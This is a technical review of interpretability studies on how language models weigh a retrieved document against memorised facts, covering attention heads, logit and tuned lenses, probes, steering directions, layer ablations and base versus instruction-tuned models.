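*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested whether some heads always promote memory and others always promote the document. If so, one could control a model by finding each kind once. The paper compared substitution conflicts, where the document is a single false sentence, with coherent conflicts, where it is a paragraph that supports the same false answer with persuasive detail.

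In substitution conflicts, the probability of the contextual answer in a small Gemma model rose most when one of four particular heads was removed. In coherent conflicts, removing two of these four lowered it. Removing one head in layer 9, for example, raised the contextual answer's probability by 0.13 when the document was a sentence and lowered it by 0.17 when it was a paragraph. By Jin and colleagues' definition, the head was a memory head in the first case and a context head in the second.

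Interventions that worked separately also interfered with one another when combined. In coherent conflicts, removing the most helpful head raised the memorised answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, through which late heads receive the output of earlier ones, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

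They call their explanation superposition, meaning that one head can serve both sources at once. To show how this could arise, they analyse a two-layer network with one head per layer. It learns to recall facts, such as a country's capital, and also to copy, by predicting the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A single head in the second layer can do both. Let $C_1$ be the attention score it gives to the word it could copy and $C_2$ the score it gives to the subject of a memorised fact. Let $C_3$ and $C_4$ be the strengths with which it writes the copied and the memorised answer. Since softmax makes the attention weights proportional to $e^{C_1}$ and $e^{C_2}$, the network gives the memorised answer when

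$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the copied answer otherwise. Li and colleagues expect these quantities to vary between prompts in real models, which would let the same head favour different sources. The derivation proves that such a head can exist and that training can produce it in a simplified setting, not that Gemma's heads work this way.

Their remedy, JuICE (Just Run Twice), uses only heads whose scaling helps in every kind of conflict. It identifies these heads from four examples, saves their outputs during a first run of the model, and adds scaled copies of those outputs during a second run. Because the copies come from an unmodified run, changing one head can't distort the correction at another. The table gives the percentage of memorised answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. "Pruning" is Jin and colleagues' method, and "one run" is JuICE without the saved outputs.

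| Memorised answers, % | No document | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, pruning | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama2-7B, unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama2-7B, pruning | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama2-7B, one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama2-7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

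The method can also favour the document's answer. It raised Llama2-7B's average accuracy from 34.9% to 66.6% on five datasets where that answer counts as correct.

With a false paragraph in the prompt, both models almost never gave the memorised answer, but scaling a few attention heads made them give it nearly as often as they did with no document (last column of the table). Any early suppression therefore leaves the fact retrievable, though it may still weaken recall, because the scaled heads could be amplifying a weak remaining signal.

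### The gap between the answers in 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the world-capitals experiment on a much wider range of models in *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026). They tested seven Pythia, four GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 and nine Ministral-3 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The main dataset had 47,299 prompts about 218 countries, in the same form as the prompt about Poland and London.

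To see where the two answers separate, they applied the logit lens to the last prompt token after every layer $l$ and computed

$$\Delta_l = \log p_l(c_{\text{ctx}}) - \log p_l(c_{\text{mem}}),$$

where $c_{\text{ctx}}$ and $c_{\text{mem}}$ are the first tokens of the contextual and the memorised answer. A positive gap means that the document's answer is ahead. They averaged the gap over 500 prompts in each of four conditions, with and without unrelated text before the question, and with the false statement either in its usual form or negated.

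In every model family, the gap between the answers opened decisively only in the second half of the network, but the models differed widely in which answer usually won. On the standard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct gave the memorised capital about 88% of the time, and Qwen3-14B gave it about 1%. A late gap therefore doesn't indicate that the model will give the memorised answer.

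Averages have a drawback here, since they can hide prompts in which one answer leads in the middle layers and the other overtakes it.

### What changes the winner

Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Across all 31 models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and the share of memorised answers was 0.53, on a scale where 1 would mean that every larger model gave more of them. Some of this correlation arises because smaller models had memorised fewer of the facts, rather than because they relied less on the ones they had. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the books' authors even when they weren't shown a false statement, so they had no memorised answer to compete with the document's. Post-training had no consistent effect across model families.

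Seventeen of the 31 models also clearly gave more memorised answers about countries that appear more often in ordinary text, but Qwen3-32B showed almost no such relationship. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes* study found a similar effect in all five of its models when they had already given their own answer. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a subject's popularity reduced the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%.

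The wording of the question could matter far more than either factor. With the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital. When the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question, it preferred the memorised capital in 95% of cases, although the model's weights and the preceding false statement were unchanged.

Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens increased the share of contextual answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. The base version of Qwen3-8B changed most, from 39% to 97%. Unrelated text had less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, and the share of contextual answers from Pythia-2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. In the smallest Ministral-3 base model, the same text reduced the share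 by 38.8 percentage points.

The false statement had less influence on Pythia-2.8B when it came right before the question, after the plant-cell text. In that order, only 41% of the model's answers were contextual.

Other changes to the prompt suggest that the smallest models mostly copy. When the statement read "is not London", Pythia-12B's contextual answers fell from 51% to 9%, as they should, but Pythia-160M's stayed at about 96%. Repeating the false statement once raised contextual answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

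The late layers may still push constantly toward memory, but these results show that any such push is often too weak to determine the answer, because a few words elsewhere in the prompt can reverse the outcome.

### A choice made before the answer appears

The late gap shows when an answer becomes decodable, but the model may have selected a source earlier. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) separated these two events in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained the model to follow an instruction to either use or ignore a false document, then compared pairs of prompts that differed only in that instruction.

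Minder and colleagues found that replacing the attention outputs at the last prompt token in layers 12 to 16 with those from the other prompt was enough to switch the source of the answer. But when they switched the model from memory to the document, the document's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. They read the middle layers by using the model itself to translate hidden states into words, so this delay doesn't depend on the logit lens. They infer that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use and that later layers retrieve the answer from that source. Layer 24 seemed essential for answers from either source.

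They then looked for a single direction $u$ in the hidden state after layer 16 that represents the choice. Given such a direction, with length 1, one can remove the state's own component along it and insert a chosen value $c$:

$$\tilde h = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u .$$

With no instruction in the prompt, setting $c$ to 6 made the model use the document, and setting it to −6 made it use memory. The model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. The same direction worked in the instruction-tuned model without the special training (73%), and in the base model when the prompt included worked examples.

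This is the strongest evidence that the choice of source comes before the visible answer, because changing one number in the middle of the network changes what later layers produce. It also means the third account needs revising, since the late layers in this model retrieve the answer from whichever source the earlier layers have selected, rather than just putting a finished answer into words. In an ordinary RAG prompt, which has no explicit instruction about sources, the selection could still happen later or more gradually.

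### Late components that carry the document

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looked for the components that respond most to the document. They deleted the sentence that a model's response depended on most, then used the logit lens to measure, for every token of the response, how much this changed the output of each attention head and feed-forward layer. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, the most affected heads were mostly in the higher layers, and the most affected feed-forward layers were in the middle and higher layers.

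In one of their examples, Qwen2-1.5B was given a passage that mentions "a pair of wings" and asked how many wings a mosquito has. It answered two. In its upper layers, the lens decoded several words of the response, including "wings", first as Chinese and then as English, so the idea was evidently present before the English word that the model would output. The late feed-forward layers also made the correct English words much more probable.

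Late components can also affect whether an answer is right. In Qwen2-7B, the researchers turned down the five most document-sensitive heads and feed-forward layers whenever these pushed the prediction away from the response. The model then contradicted an answer in its documents 8.2% of the time, down from 13.4%. Doing the same to random components lowered the rate only to 12.7%. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference is about ten answers.

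Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, a study from September 2026, worked with features, which are directions in the hidden state that ideally each represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder finds them by learning to rebuild each hidden state from a small selection out of a very large set, here about 131,000 per layer. Steering adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the state at the last prompt token:

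$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Earlier methods steered many features that correlated with following the document. Zhang and colleagues found that steering only a few of them often worked better. They strengthened one feature at a time, recorded which others became more active, and kept the features that many others activated. This left only eight features in Gemma-2-9B.

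They tested the method on questions where a model had kept its memorised answer despite a contradicting passage. On NQ-Swap, steering the eight features made Gemma-2-9B give the passage's answer in 79.3% of these cases, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method. The average gain over that method across three models and two datasets was about 10 points, but more than half of it came from Gemma-2-9B on one dataset. Where Gemma already followed the NQ-Swap passage, the new method kept 99.2% of its answers correct, compared with 76.8% for the earlier method.

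The most effective feature in Gemma-2-9B was in layer 28 of 42, and the researchers estimate that its pattern forms and operates mainly in layers 26 to 29. Strengthening it made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the document. So two thirds of the way through the network, the outcome could still change, and later heads could still take the answer from the document.

### What would count against this view

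If late layers do not themselves favour either source, the direction in which they shift the output should depend on the prompt. They should shift it toward the document's answer when the wording or a persuasive passage favours the document, and toward the memorised answer otherwise. A consistent shift toward the memorised answer, even on prompts where the document's answer wins, would count against this view.

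Some evidence goes against the simplest form of this view, in which late layers only express whichever answer is ahead. *CoRect* (2026) reports cases in which the logit lens ranks the correct answer highly in the middle layers but the model outputs something else. The correct answer faded in the later stages in 154 cases and stayed dominant until the very last step in 128. Late processing can therefore reverse a lead, but showing that it favours memory would also require counting reversals in the other direction, where a memorised answer leads in the middle layers and the document's answer wins.

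Answers can also compete in the late layers when there is no document. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a model that had memorised contradictory facts with one that had not. The two models' average uncertainty about the next token fell similarly through the middle layers and diverged only in the last eight layers, from layer 40 on. Disturbance in the late layers may therefore come from having two candidate answers, whatever their sources.

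Qwen3-14B would make a good test case because it almost always gives the document's capital with one wording of the question and the memorised capital with another. Fouilhé and colleagues' four layer-by-layer conditions varied the filler and the negation, but not the wording of the question. If late layers have no bias toward either source, the gap between London and Warsaw should open toward the document's answer, London, with the first wording and toward the memorised answer, Warsaw, with the second. If late layers are biased toward memory, the gap should shrink or turn toward Warsaw near the end with both wordings, even when the final answer is London.

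## What a late return toward the no-document state shows

Yeh and Li infer from the late return that the last layers favour memory. But the final states of the two runs could be alike even if their answers came from different sources. Both runs may be about to produce the same answer, or the states may share content that has little to do with the answer.

### When the document and memory agree

Suppose a model answers "Jimi Hendrix" both with and without the relevant passage. Its final state must give "Jimi" a high score in both runs, so the two states should be similar in the components that the output matrix uses. We would expect this similarity whether the late layers recalled the name, earlier layers copied it from the passage, or the model did some of each, so finding it doesn't show which of these happened.

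Judging by its accuracy, Gemma gave the same correct answer with and without a relevant document on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions.

PopQA is a better test because Gemma failed 134 of the 200 questions by itself. With a relevant document, it answered 70.5% of those correctly. The document changed the answer to nearly half the questions, yet the probe distance fell about as much as on TriviaQA, so agreement can't fully explain the drop. The result is also hard to reconcile with the memory reading, because if the late layers had restored Gemma's no-document answers, it should have got these questions wrong again. The part of the state that returned toward the no-document state was apparently not the part that determines the answer.

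### Similar states, different answers

A small example shows how this can happen. Take two states with three coordinates each, and an output matrix that multiplies the second coordinate by 5 to score "Hendrix" and the third by 5 to score "Clapton":

$$a = (10, 1, 0), \qquad b = (10, 0, 1), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99 .$$

State $a$ gives Hendrix a score of 5 and Clapton a score of 0, so softmax gives Hendrix a probability of $e^5/(e^5+1) \approx 0.993$. State $b$ gives Clapton the same probability. The large first coordinate makes the states nearly parallel but does not affect the choice between the names.

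Two states can also point in nearly opposite directions and still produce the same answer, as $a$ and $(-10, 1, 0)$ do with a cosine of −0.98. A wide gap between two states in the middle layers therefore does not prove that they hold different answers.

Real hidden states can be just as lopsided. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that two dimensions dominate the variation in Pythia 12B's hidden states from an early layer onward. In a question-answering prompt, the shared part could encode that the reply will probably start with a name, or that the model will answer rather than refuse.

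### Refusals in the plots

Refusals are a particular problem for the PCA plots. On TriviaQA, Gemma declined to answer about 98% of questions when given a random document. With a distracting document it declined 62% of easy questions and 74% of hard ones, and with a relevant document only 3% and 7%. If some prompts nearly always lead to refusals and others almost never do, the main direction in the plot may simply separate refusing from answering. Prompts with a relevant document would then sit near those without a document because both usually lead to an answer.

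Random documents may leave the state far from the no-document state because the model is about to refuse. Consistent with this, Yeh and Li report that models refuse most often when the state is least similar to the no-document state. Refusal is therefore a simpler explanation for the contrast between random and relevant documents, which had looked like the best evidence that the return involves memory.

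However, random documents can't explain the fall in the probe distances, because those probes compared only prompts with a relevant document and prompts with no document.

### What the probes detect

The probe results partly address these objections. Probes can still detect in the last layer whether the prompt contained a relevant document, so the late layers don't erase the document's effect. The smaller distance also doesn't necessarily mean that the effect has weakened, because the researchers rescaled every state to length 1 before measuring the distance.

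Suppose that adding a document moves the state by an amount $a$ in one direction, and that everything else that varies between questions has size $r$. Leaving aside the reduction to 16 dimensions, the distance after rescaling is

$$d = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + r^2}} .$$

Gemma's distances on TriviaQA, 0.54 in a middle layer and 0.31 in the last, correspond to $r \approx 1.6a$ and $r \approx 3.1a$. The distance could therefore fall this much without any change in the document's contribution, if the other differences between questions roughly doubled. That is plausible, since the last layers have to distinguish "Jimi" from the first token of every other answer. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) also found that feed-forward layers near the end of the network write the largest vectors, in all eleven models measured.

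These probes also can't track the document's answer. Each probe uses a single boundary for many questions with different answers, so it must rely on something common to all prompts with relevant documents, perhaps just the presence of a passage before the question. Information about the answer could grow while the probe distance shrinks, or disappear while the distance stays the same.

### Probes that follow the document's answer

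A probe can track the answer itself if every prompt contains a document and the probe is trained to distinguish between the answers. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, did this with chat versions of Llama 2. For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages supporting the true answer and 100 supporting a false one. For example, some described Mike Flanagan as a film director and others as a graphic designer. The model read one passage at a time, followed by the same question, and the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the model's hidden states whether the passage supported the true or the false answer.

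Like Yuan and colleagues, the researchers measured V-usable information, but they used a separate trained probe for each layer instead of the logit lens. At the question's last token, the information increased with depth. It stayed high to the end in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but decreased somewhat in the last few layers of the 70-billion-parameter model.

In the lower layers, words such as "Mike" and "occupation" carried more of this information than the rest of the question did, but in later layers the other tokens carried more. This fits the early account, in which the document affects the entity's tokens before the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

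A probe might succeed on the Flanagan question by detecting that a passage contradicts memory, even if the state contains no trace of "graphic designer". Ju and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the password of the president's laptop, which no model could have memorised. Each passage gave one of four random passwords, so a perfect probe would gain $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The table shows the average number of bits in selected layers of the largest model, which has 80 layers, with and without irrelevant passages after the relevant one.

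| Irrelevant passages | Layers 25–29 | 35–39 | 45–49 | 55–59 | 65–69 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −0.53 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −0.44 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.08 | 0.43 |

A negative value means that the trained probe did worse on new passages than a guess that ignores the hidden state.

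Without irrelevant passages, the information peaks at 1.87 bits in layers 50 to 54 and falls to about half of that by the final layer, but the model still gives the right password about 98% of the time. It has no memorised password to return to, so the decline must have another cause. If the question's last token is not the last token of the prompt, later tokens could be carrying the password to the output instead. So a late loss of readable document information does not by itself show that the model is returning to a memorised answer.

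Ju and colleagues describe the effect of irrelevant passages as forgetting, because the information in layers 35 to 39 drops from 1.08 bits to below zero. "Delay" may be a better word, since the information is back near its original level by layers 45 to 49 and the answers remain almost perfect. The attention heads can still attend to the password in the prompt, so the model may copy it later when there is more text to search.

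These results need not contradict the logit-lens curves from Yuan and colleagues, in which the document's answer becomes less probable in the last layers of Llama models. A late layer can make the model less certain of an answer without removing the information that identifies it, so a trained probe would still find the answer while the lens showed a decline.

### How far to trust the logit lens

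The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add. If they add something similar on every prompt, the omission biases every reading in the same direction.

Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how often the lens and the model's final layer predict each word, averaged over a large amount of text. The bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had read last.

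Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's state into the form that the last layer uses:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The tuned lens uses a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$, trained to make the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This greatly reduces the bias. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that facts often appear much earlier in the tuned lens than in the logit lens. An answer that the logit lens first shows in the second half of a network may therefore have been present in earlier layers. However, because the tuned lens is trained to match the output, it isn't a neutral test of whether a middle layer's prediction differed from the output.

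A late decline can also be real but unrelated to memory. Lad and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens (prediction neurons) or lower them (suppression neurons). Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain near the end, which the researchers interpret as a correction of overconfidence. They observed this on ordinary text, so the declines that Yuan and colleagues found could be the same correction, occurring on prompts that happen to contain a document.

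*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looked for these neurons in newer models, including looped models, which run one block of layers repeatedly. In most of the looped models, the neurons were concentrated in the final layers, which run only once.

Late layers also choose between candidates when there is no retrieved document. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on multiple-choice questions. Models moved the valid options to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network and chose between them in the second. On a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer. A late change in the top-ranked answer is therefore a normal part of answering.

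The feed-forward scores in *ReDeEP* and *LFD* have the same problems as the lens, and one more. They measure how much a layer changes the predicted distribution, but not in which direction. Suppose Hendrix and Clapton each have a probability of 0.5 before a feed-forward layer. If the layer moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.10, and it is the same if the layer moves them to 0.1 and 0.9. A layer that strengthens the document's answer therefore gets the same "parametric knowledge" score as one that strengthens the memorised answer.

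### Removing layers with and without evidence

Interventions avoid some of these problems. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and tested the model on multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. Evidence raised accuracy almost regardless of which layer was missing, and it helped most when the missing layer was in the middle or later part of the network.

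Removing a single late layer generally lowered accuracy both with and without evidence, but by less with evidence. If the layer had been pulling the model away from the evidence, removing it should have raised accuracy when evidence was present. The late layers apparently helped the model answer correctly, and the evidence partly compensated when one was removed. For example, a model that can read a fact in the prompt depends less on a layer that helps recall it.

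This counts against a strong harmful effect from any one layer, but not against weak effects spread over many. The evidence also supported the right answer, so these questions can't show whether a layer relies more on the evidence or on memorised facts when the two disagree. The multiple-choice format may also hide some damage. On the exam benchmark MMLU, Song and colleagues found that removing middle and deep layers hurt performance much more when the model had to write its answer than when the researchers compared the likelihoods of fixed options.

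### What happens to the state in a conflict

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, separated documents that agree with memory from documents that contradict it. For each statement, they prompted four instruction-tuned models to support it and to refute it, with and without a document. They then subtracted the last prompt token's state for the false response from its state for the true one, and measured the angle between the results with and without the document:

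$$v_l = h_l^{\text{true}} - h_l^{\text{false}}, \qquad \theta_l = \arccos\big(\cos(v_l^{\text{doc}},\, v_l^{\text{no doc}})\big).$$

The subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, such as the answer format and the mere presence of a document, so it addresses part of the shared-content objection.

The vectors $v_l$ were nearly at right angles in the early layers and most alike in the middle ones, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. After that, the angle stayed about the same for most datasets. But for documents written to contradict memory, it grew again in the later layers of three of the four models, which is the opposite of a late return.

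The last layer shows the same dependence on agreement. In Llama, a document that contradicted memory turned the vector 13 degrees further than a mismatched document from the same dataset did, while one that agreed with memory turned it 10 degrees less. In the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, contradicting documents produced little of this extra turn. At least in Llama, then, the state seems to end up close to the no-document state when document and memory agree.

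The study's measurements differ somewhat from Yeh and Li's, though. The prompt tells the model which verdict to defend, and every reply begins with a closing bracket, so the last state does not produce the verdict. The angle was also only weakly related to the probabilities of "True" and "False". But Adarsh and colleagues found that adding these vectors to the hidden states reliably reversed the models' responses, so the directions affect the output even if the angle between them predicts it poorly.

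Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, also found that statements matching what a model had memorised and statements contradicting it produced two groups of hidden states, which a linear probe could separate. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence between the groups rose from 0.32 at layer 2 to 0.66 at layer 32, though it dipped in between. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states was 97% accurate on new examples from the same dataset and 82% to 88% accurate on three other datasets.

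The late layers therefore still encode that a statement conflicts with memory, and may make the conflict more distinct. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses this signal to mark statements that the model should attend to more. But the signal could be equally clear whether the model goes on to follow the document or its memory.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would change what the late layers contribute on prompts where the two sources disagree. The prompts should include knowledge conflicts and hard queries where the model's own guess is wrong. The document's answer $c$ and the model's own answer $m$ must begin with different tokens. Experimenters would also need to exclude prompts that lead to a refusal in either run and make both replies start the same way.

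Copying the last prompt token's whole state from the no-document run into the document run at a late layer is the obvious method, but it would reveal little about whether the late layers favour memory. A late state already contains its run's answer, so the patched model would give $m$ either way. When Gupta and colleagues copied late states from a sentiment task into runs on exam questions, the model answered the exam questions with "positive" or "negative".

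It would be better to keep the document run's state at some middle layer $k$ and replace only what the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_k^{\text{doc}} + \sum_{l>k} u_l .$$

Here $u_l$ is the vector that layer $l$ adds at the last prompt token. One would compute the output with the $u_l$ from the document run, with those from the no-document run, and, as a neutral baseline, with their averages over many unrelated questions. Setting $u_l$ to zero would be riskier, because Lad and colleagues found that removing the last layer breaks a model.

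For each version, let $g = \log P(c) - \log P(m)$, the model's preference for the document's answer. The comparison is then

$$r = \frac{g_{\text{avg}} - g_{\text{doc}}}{g_{\text{avg}} - g_{\text{no doc}}},$$

with the numerator and denominator each averaged over prompts before dividing. The denominator is the strength with which late layers push toward $m$ when there is no document, and the numerator is the strength of the same push when there is one. If the denominator is clearly positive, an $r$ near 1 means that the document does nothing to restrain the push toward memory. An $r$ near 0 means that the late layers favour neither answer, and a negative $r$ means that they favour the document.

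A positive $r$ on prompts where the model still gives the document's answer would be strong evidence that late layers are biased toward memory. If late layers only strengthen whichever answer is ahead, $r$ should be negative on those prompts and positive on prompts where the model gives the memorised answer. If early layers suppress memorised information, $r$ should be small when the document and memory conflict, because late layers would have little of that information to use.

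The experimenters should also report the probabilities of $c$ and $m$ separately, because the preference can shift when only one of them changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* did this for models that had memorised two contradictory facts, patching the last prompt token and recording the change in both answers. Its results also suggest replacing many layers together, since patching the most effective single attention layer in GPT-2 XL changed the answer about invented people in only 23.5% of cases.

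Replacing all the later additions at once may create a state that the model never produces by itself. Repeating the test with different values of $k$ would show how much the result depends on where the two runs are joined. A further run with an unrelated passage of the same length, restricted to questions the model still answers, would separate the effect of the document's answer from the effect of a longer prompt.

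## Whether the pattern appears in base models

Most of Yeh and Li's experiments used instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning could have caused the late return toward the no-document state or the refusals that random documents trigger. To check, they repeated part of their analysis on the base versions of Gemma3-27B and Llama4-17B. (Qwen3-Next-80B has no public base version.) The late return appeared in both base models, but most of the refusals disappeared, so the two findings need separate explanations.

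### The late return without instruction tuning

Yeh and Li conclude from the layer-by-layer plots of the two base models that the dominance of memory in late layers is "more like a property of the transformer decoder" than a result of instruction tuning.

The main direction in the tuned models' plots may simply separate refusing from answering. Base models refuse much less often, so refusals are unlikely to explain why their relevant-document states end up near the no-document states. But Yeh and Li report probe distances only for the tuned models, so for the base models there are plots but no measurement of how much the gap shrinks.

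Random documents also leave a base model's final state near the no-document state, which is a more serious problem. The random passage about casting Warren Beatty ends up in much the same region as the passage about Hendrix. In the tuned models, random documents stayed far away, which suggested that the return to the no-document state depended on the document's content. In the base models, the late layers seem to bring all the prompts together. Closeness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reconciled the document with its memory, since the Beatty passage contains nothing to reconcile.

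If a base model answers from memory when given a useless document, that would explain why its state with a random document resembles its state with no document. It would not explain the same resemblance for relevant documents. On hard TriviaQA questions, the base Gemma answered 52.5% correctly with a relevant document and 15.6% with a random one. The relevant document evidently changed many answers, yet the states for both kinds of prompt overlap in the plot.

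### Refusals after instruction tuning

With a random document in the prompt, the base Gemma answered 89.4% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly and abstained on 3.8%, while the tuned Gemma answered 1.7% correctly and abstained on 97.6%. The table gives the percentages of correct answers and abstentions, in that order, when the document was random.

| Correct / abstained, % | Easy, base | Easy, tuned | Hard, base | Hard, tuned |
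|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 89.4 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 97.6 | 15.6 / 19.0 | 0 / 98.1 |
| Gemma, NQ | 66.5 / 21.3 | 2.2 / 97.5 | 11.1 / 35.8 | 0.4 / 97.4 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 71.5 / 4.3 | 0.2 / 94.7 | 9.7 / 4.9 | 0.1 / 92.6 |
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 65.6 / 13.5 | 1.2 / 98.3 | 23.4 / 20.8 | 0 / 95.7 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 91.0 / 1.0 | 38.7 / 58.8 | 7.6 / 6.0 | 8.7 / 79.2 |
| Llama, NQ | 76.4 / 4.1 | 34.5 / 60.2 | 15.6 / 11.4 | 4.0 / 80.5 |
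| Llama, PopQA | 74.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 20.8 / 0.5 | 0 / 99.1 |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 74.1 / 1.0 | 13.8 / 80.1 | 20.8 / 0.6 | 8.2 / 80.9 |

Base models sometimes abstain. The base Gemma did so on 35.8% of hard NQ questions and about a fifth of the easy ones. Yeh and Li therefore describe tuning as amplifying a tendency that already exists. The increase after tuning is large in every row, though, and Gemma's developers deliberately included training data that encourages refusals.

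Whether the change is an improvement depends on the question. On hard TriviaQA questions with a random document, the base Gemma answered wrongly 65.4% of the time and the tuned one only 1.9%. On easy questions, tuning eliminated nearly all the correct answers, even though the model could have given them without any document.

Given distracting documents, the base Gemma model answered 79.5% of easy TriviaQA questions correctly and 15.8% incorrectly. The tuned model abstained on 61.8% and answered 29.7% incorrectly, so it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions it tried to answer. If tuning had simply strengthened memory, the tuned model should have resisted these documents better than the base model did.

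### Architecture or pretraining

Gemma and Llama 4 share an architecture, and both were pretrained. Either the architecture or the pretraining could have produced the late return, and comparing two pretrained decoders can't separate these causes.

An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, would be a useful control. If its states also approached the no-document state in the late layers, the architecture alone would be enough to produce the pattern. If they didn't, one could repeat the plots on copies saved at different points in pretraining to see when the pattern first appears.

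The balance between memory and prompt can change while the architecture stays the same. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed models through pretraining on eight sentiment and topic datasets with flipped labels. The examples in the prompt might label happy texts as negative, so a model could either follow the examples or keep to the association it had memorised. Models often switched between the two during pretraining. On the film-review dataset IMDB, small models consistently kept to the memorised association, while large ones often followed the examples. Classifying reviews is quite different from recalling facts, but the result makes it risky to attribute a preference for memory to the architecture alone.

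### What tuning leaves in place

For simple facts, post-training seems to add to a base model's representations without replacing them. Du and colleagues copied hidden states between the base and post-trained versions of the same model while it judged whether statements were true. States from the base model almost always had the expected effect in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed to have it in the base model. For the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, the one taken from the post-trained model worked in the base model, while the one taken from the base model had limited effect in the post-trained model. Post-training therefore changed refusal more than it changed the handling of facts.

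Minder and colleagues found that base and tuned models also share a way of choosing between the document and memory. They had found the direction that switches the source in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, after training that model further on the task. They ran pairs of prompts with opposite instructions and replaced the state's component along a candidate direction in the first run with the component from the second. They then adjusted the direction, keeping the model's weights fixed, to make the first run as likely as possible to produce the second run's answer.

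With ten worked examples in the prompt, setting this component by hand in the base model gave higher accuracy than either written instructions or steering the specially trained model. Without examples, the base model's accuracy was 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. The direction worked rather poorly in a base model they had trained on the task, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction. Directions they found in the same way in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B also transferred to the base versions of those models.

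The later layers of a base model can therefore respond to this direction before any instruction tuning. But the direction can select either the retrieved document or memory, so base and tuned models that share it don't necessarily share a preference for memory.

More recently, *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B, using prompts that state a false fact. It ranked heads by how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the contextual and the memorised answer. The base and tuned versions shared eight or nine of their top ten heads. Most of the important heads were in the upper half of the network in both versions, and their median position differed by at most two layers.

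The connections between components changed more. The base and tuned versions shared 38 of their 50 strongest connections in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing heads contribute rather than building a new mechanism.

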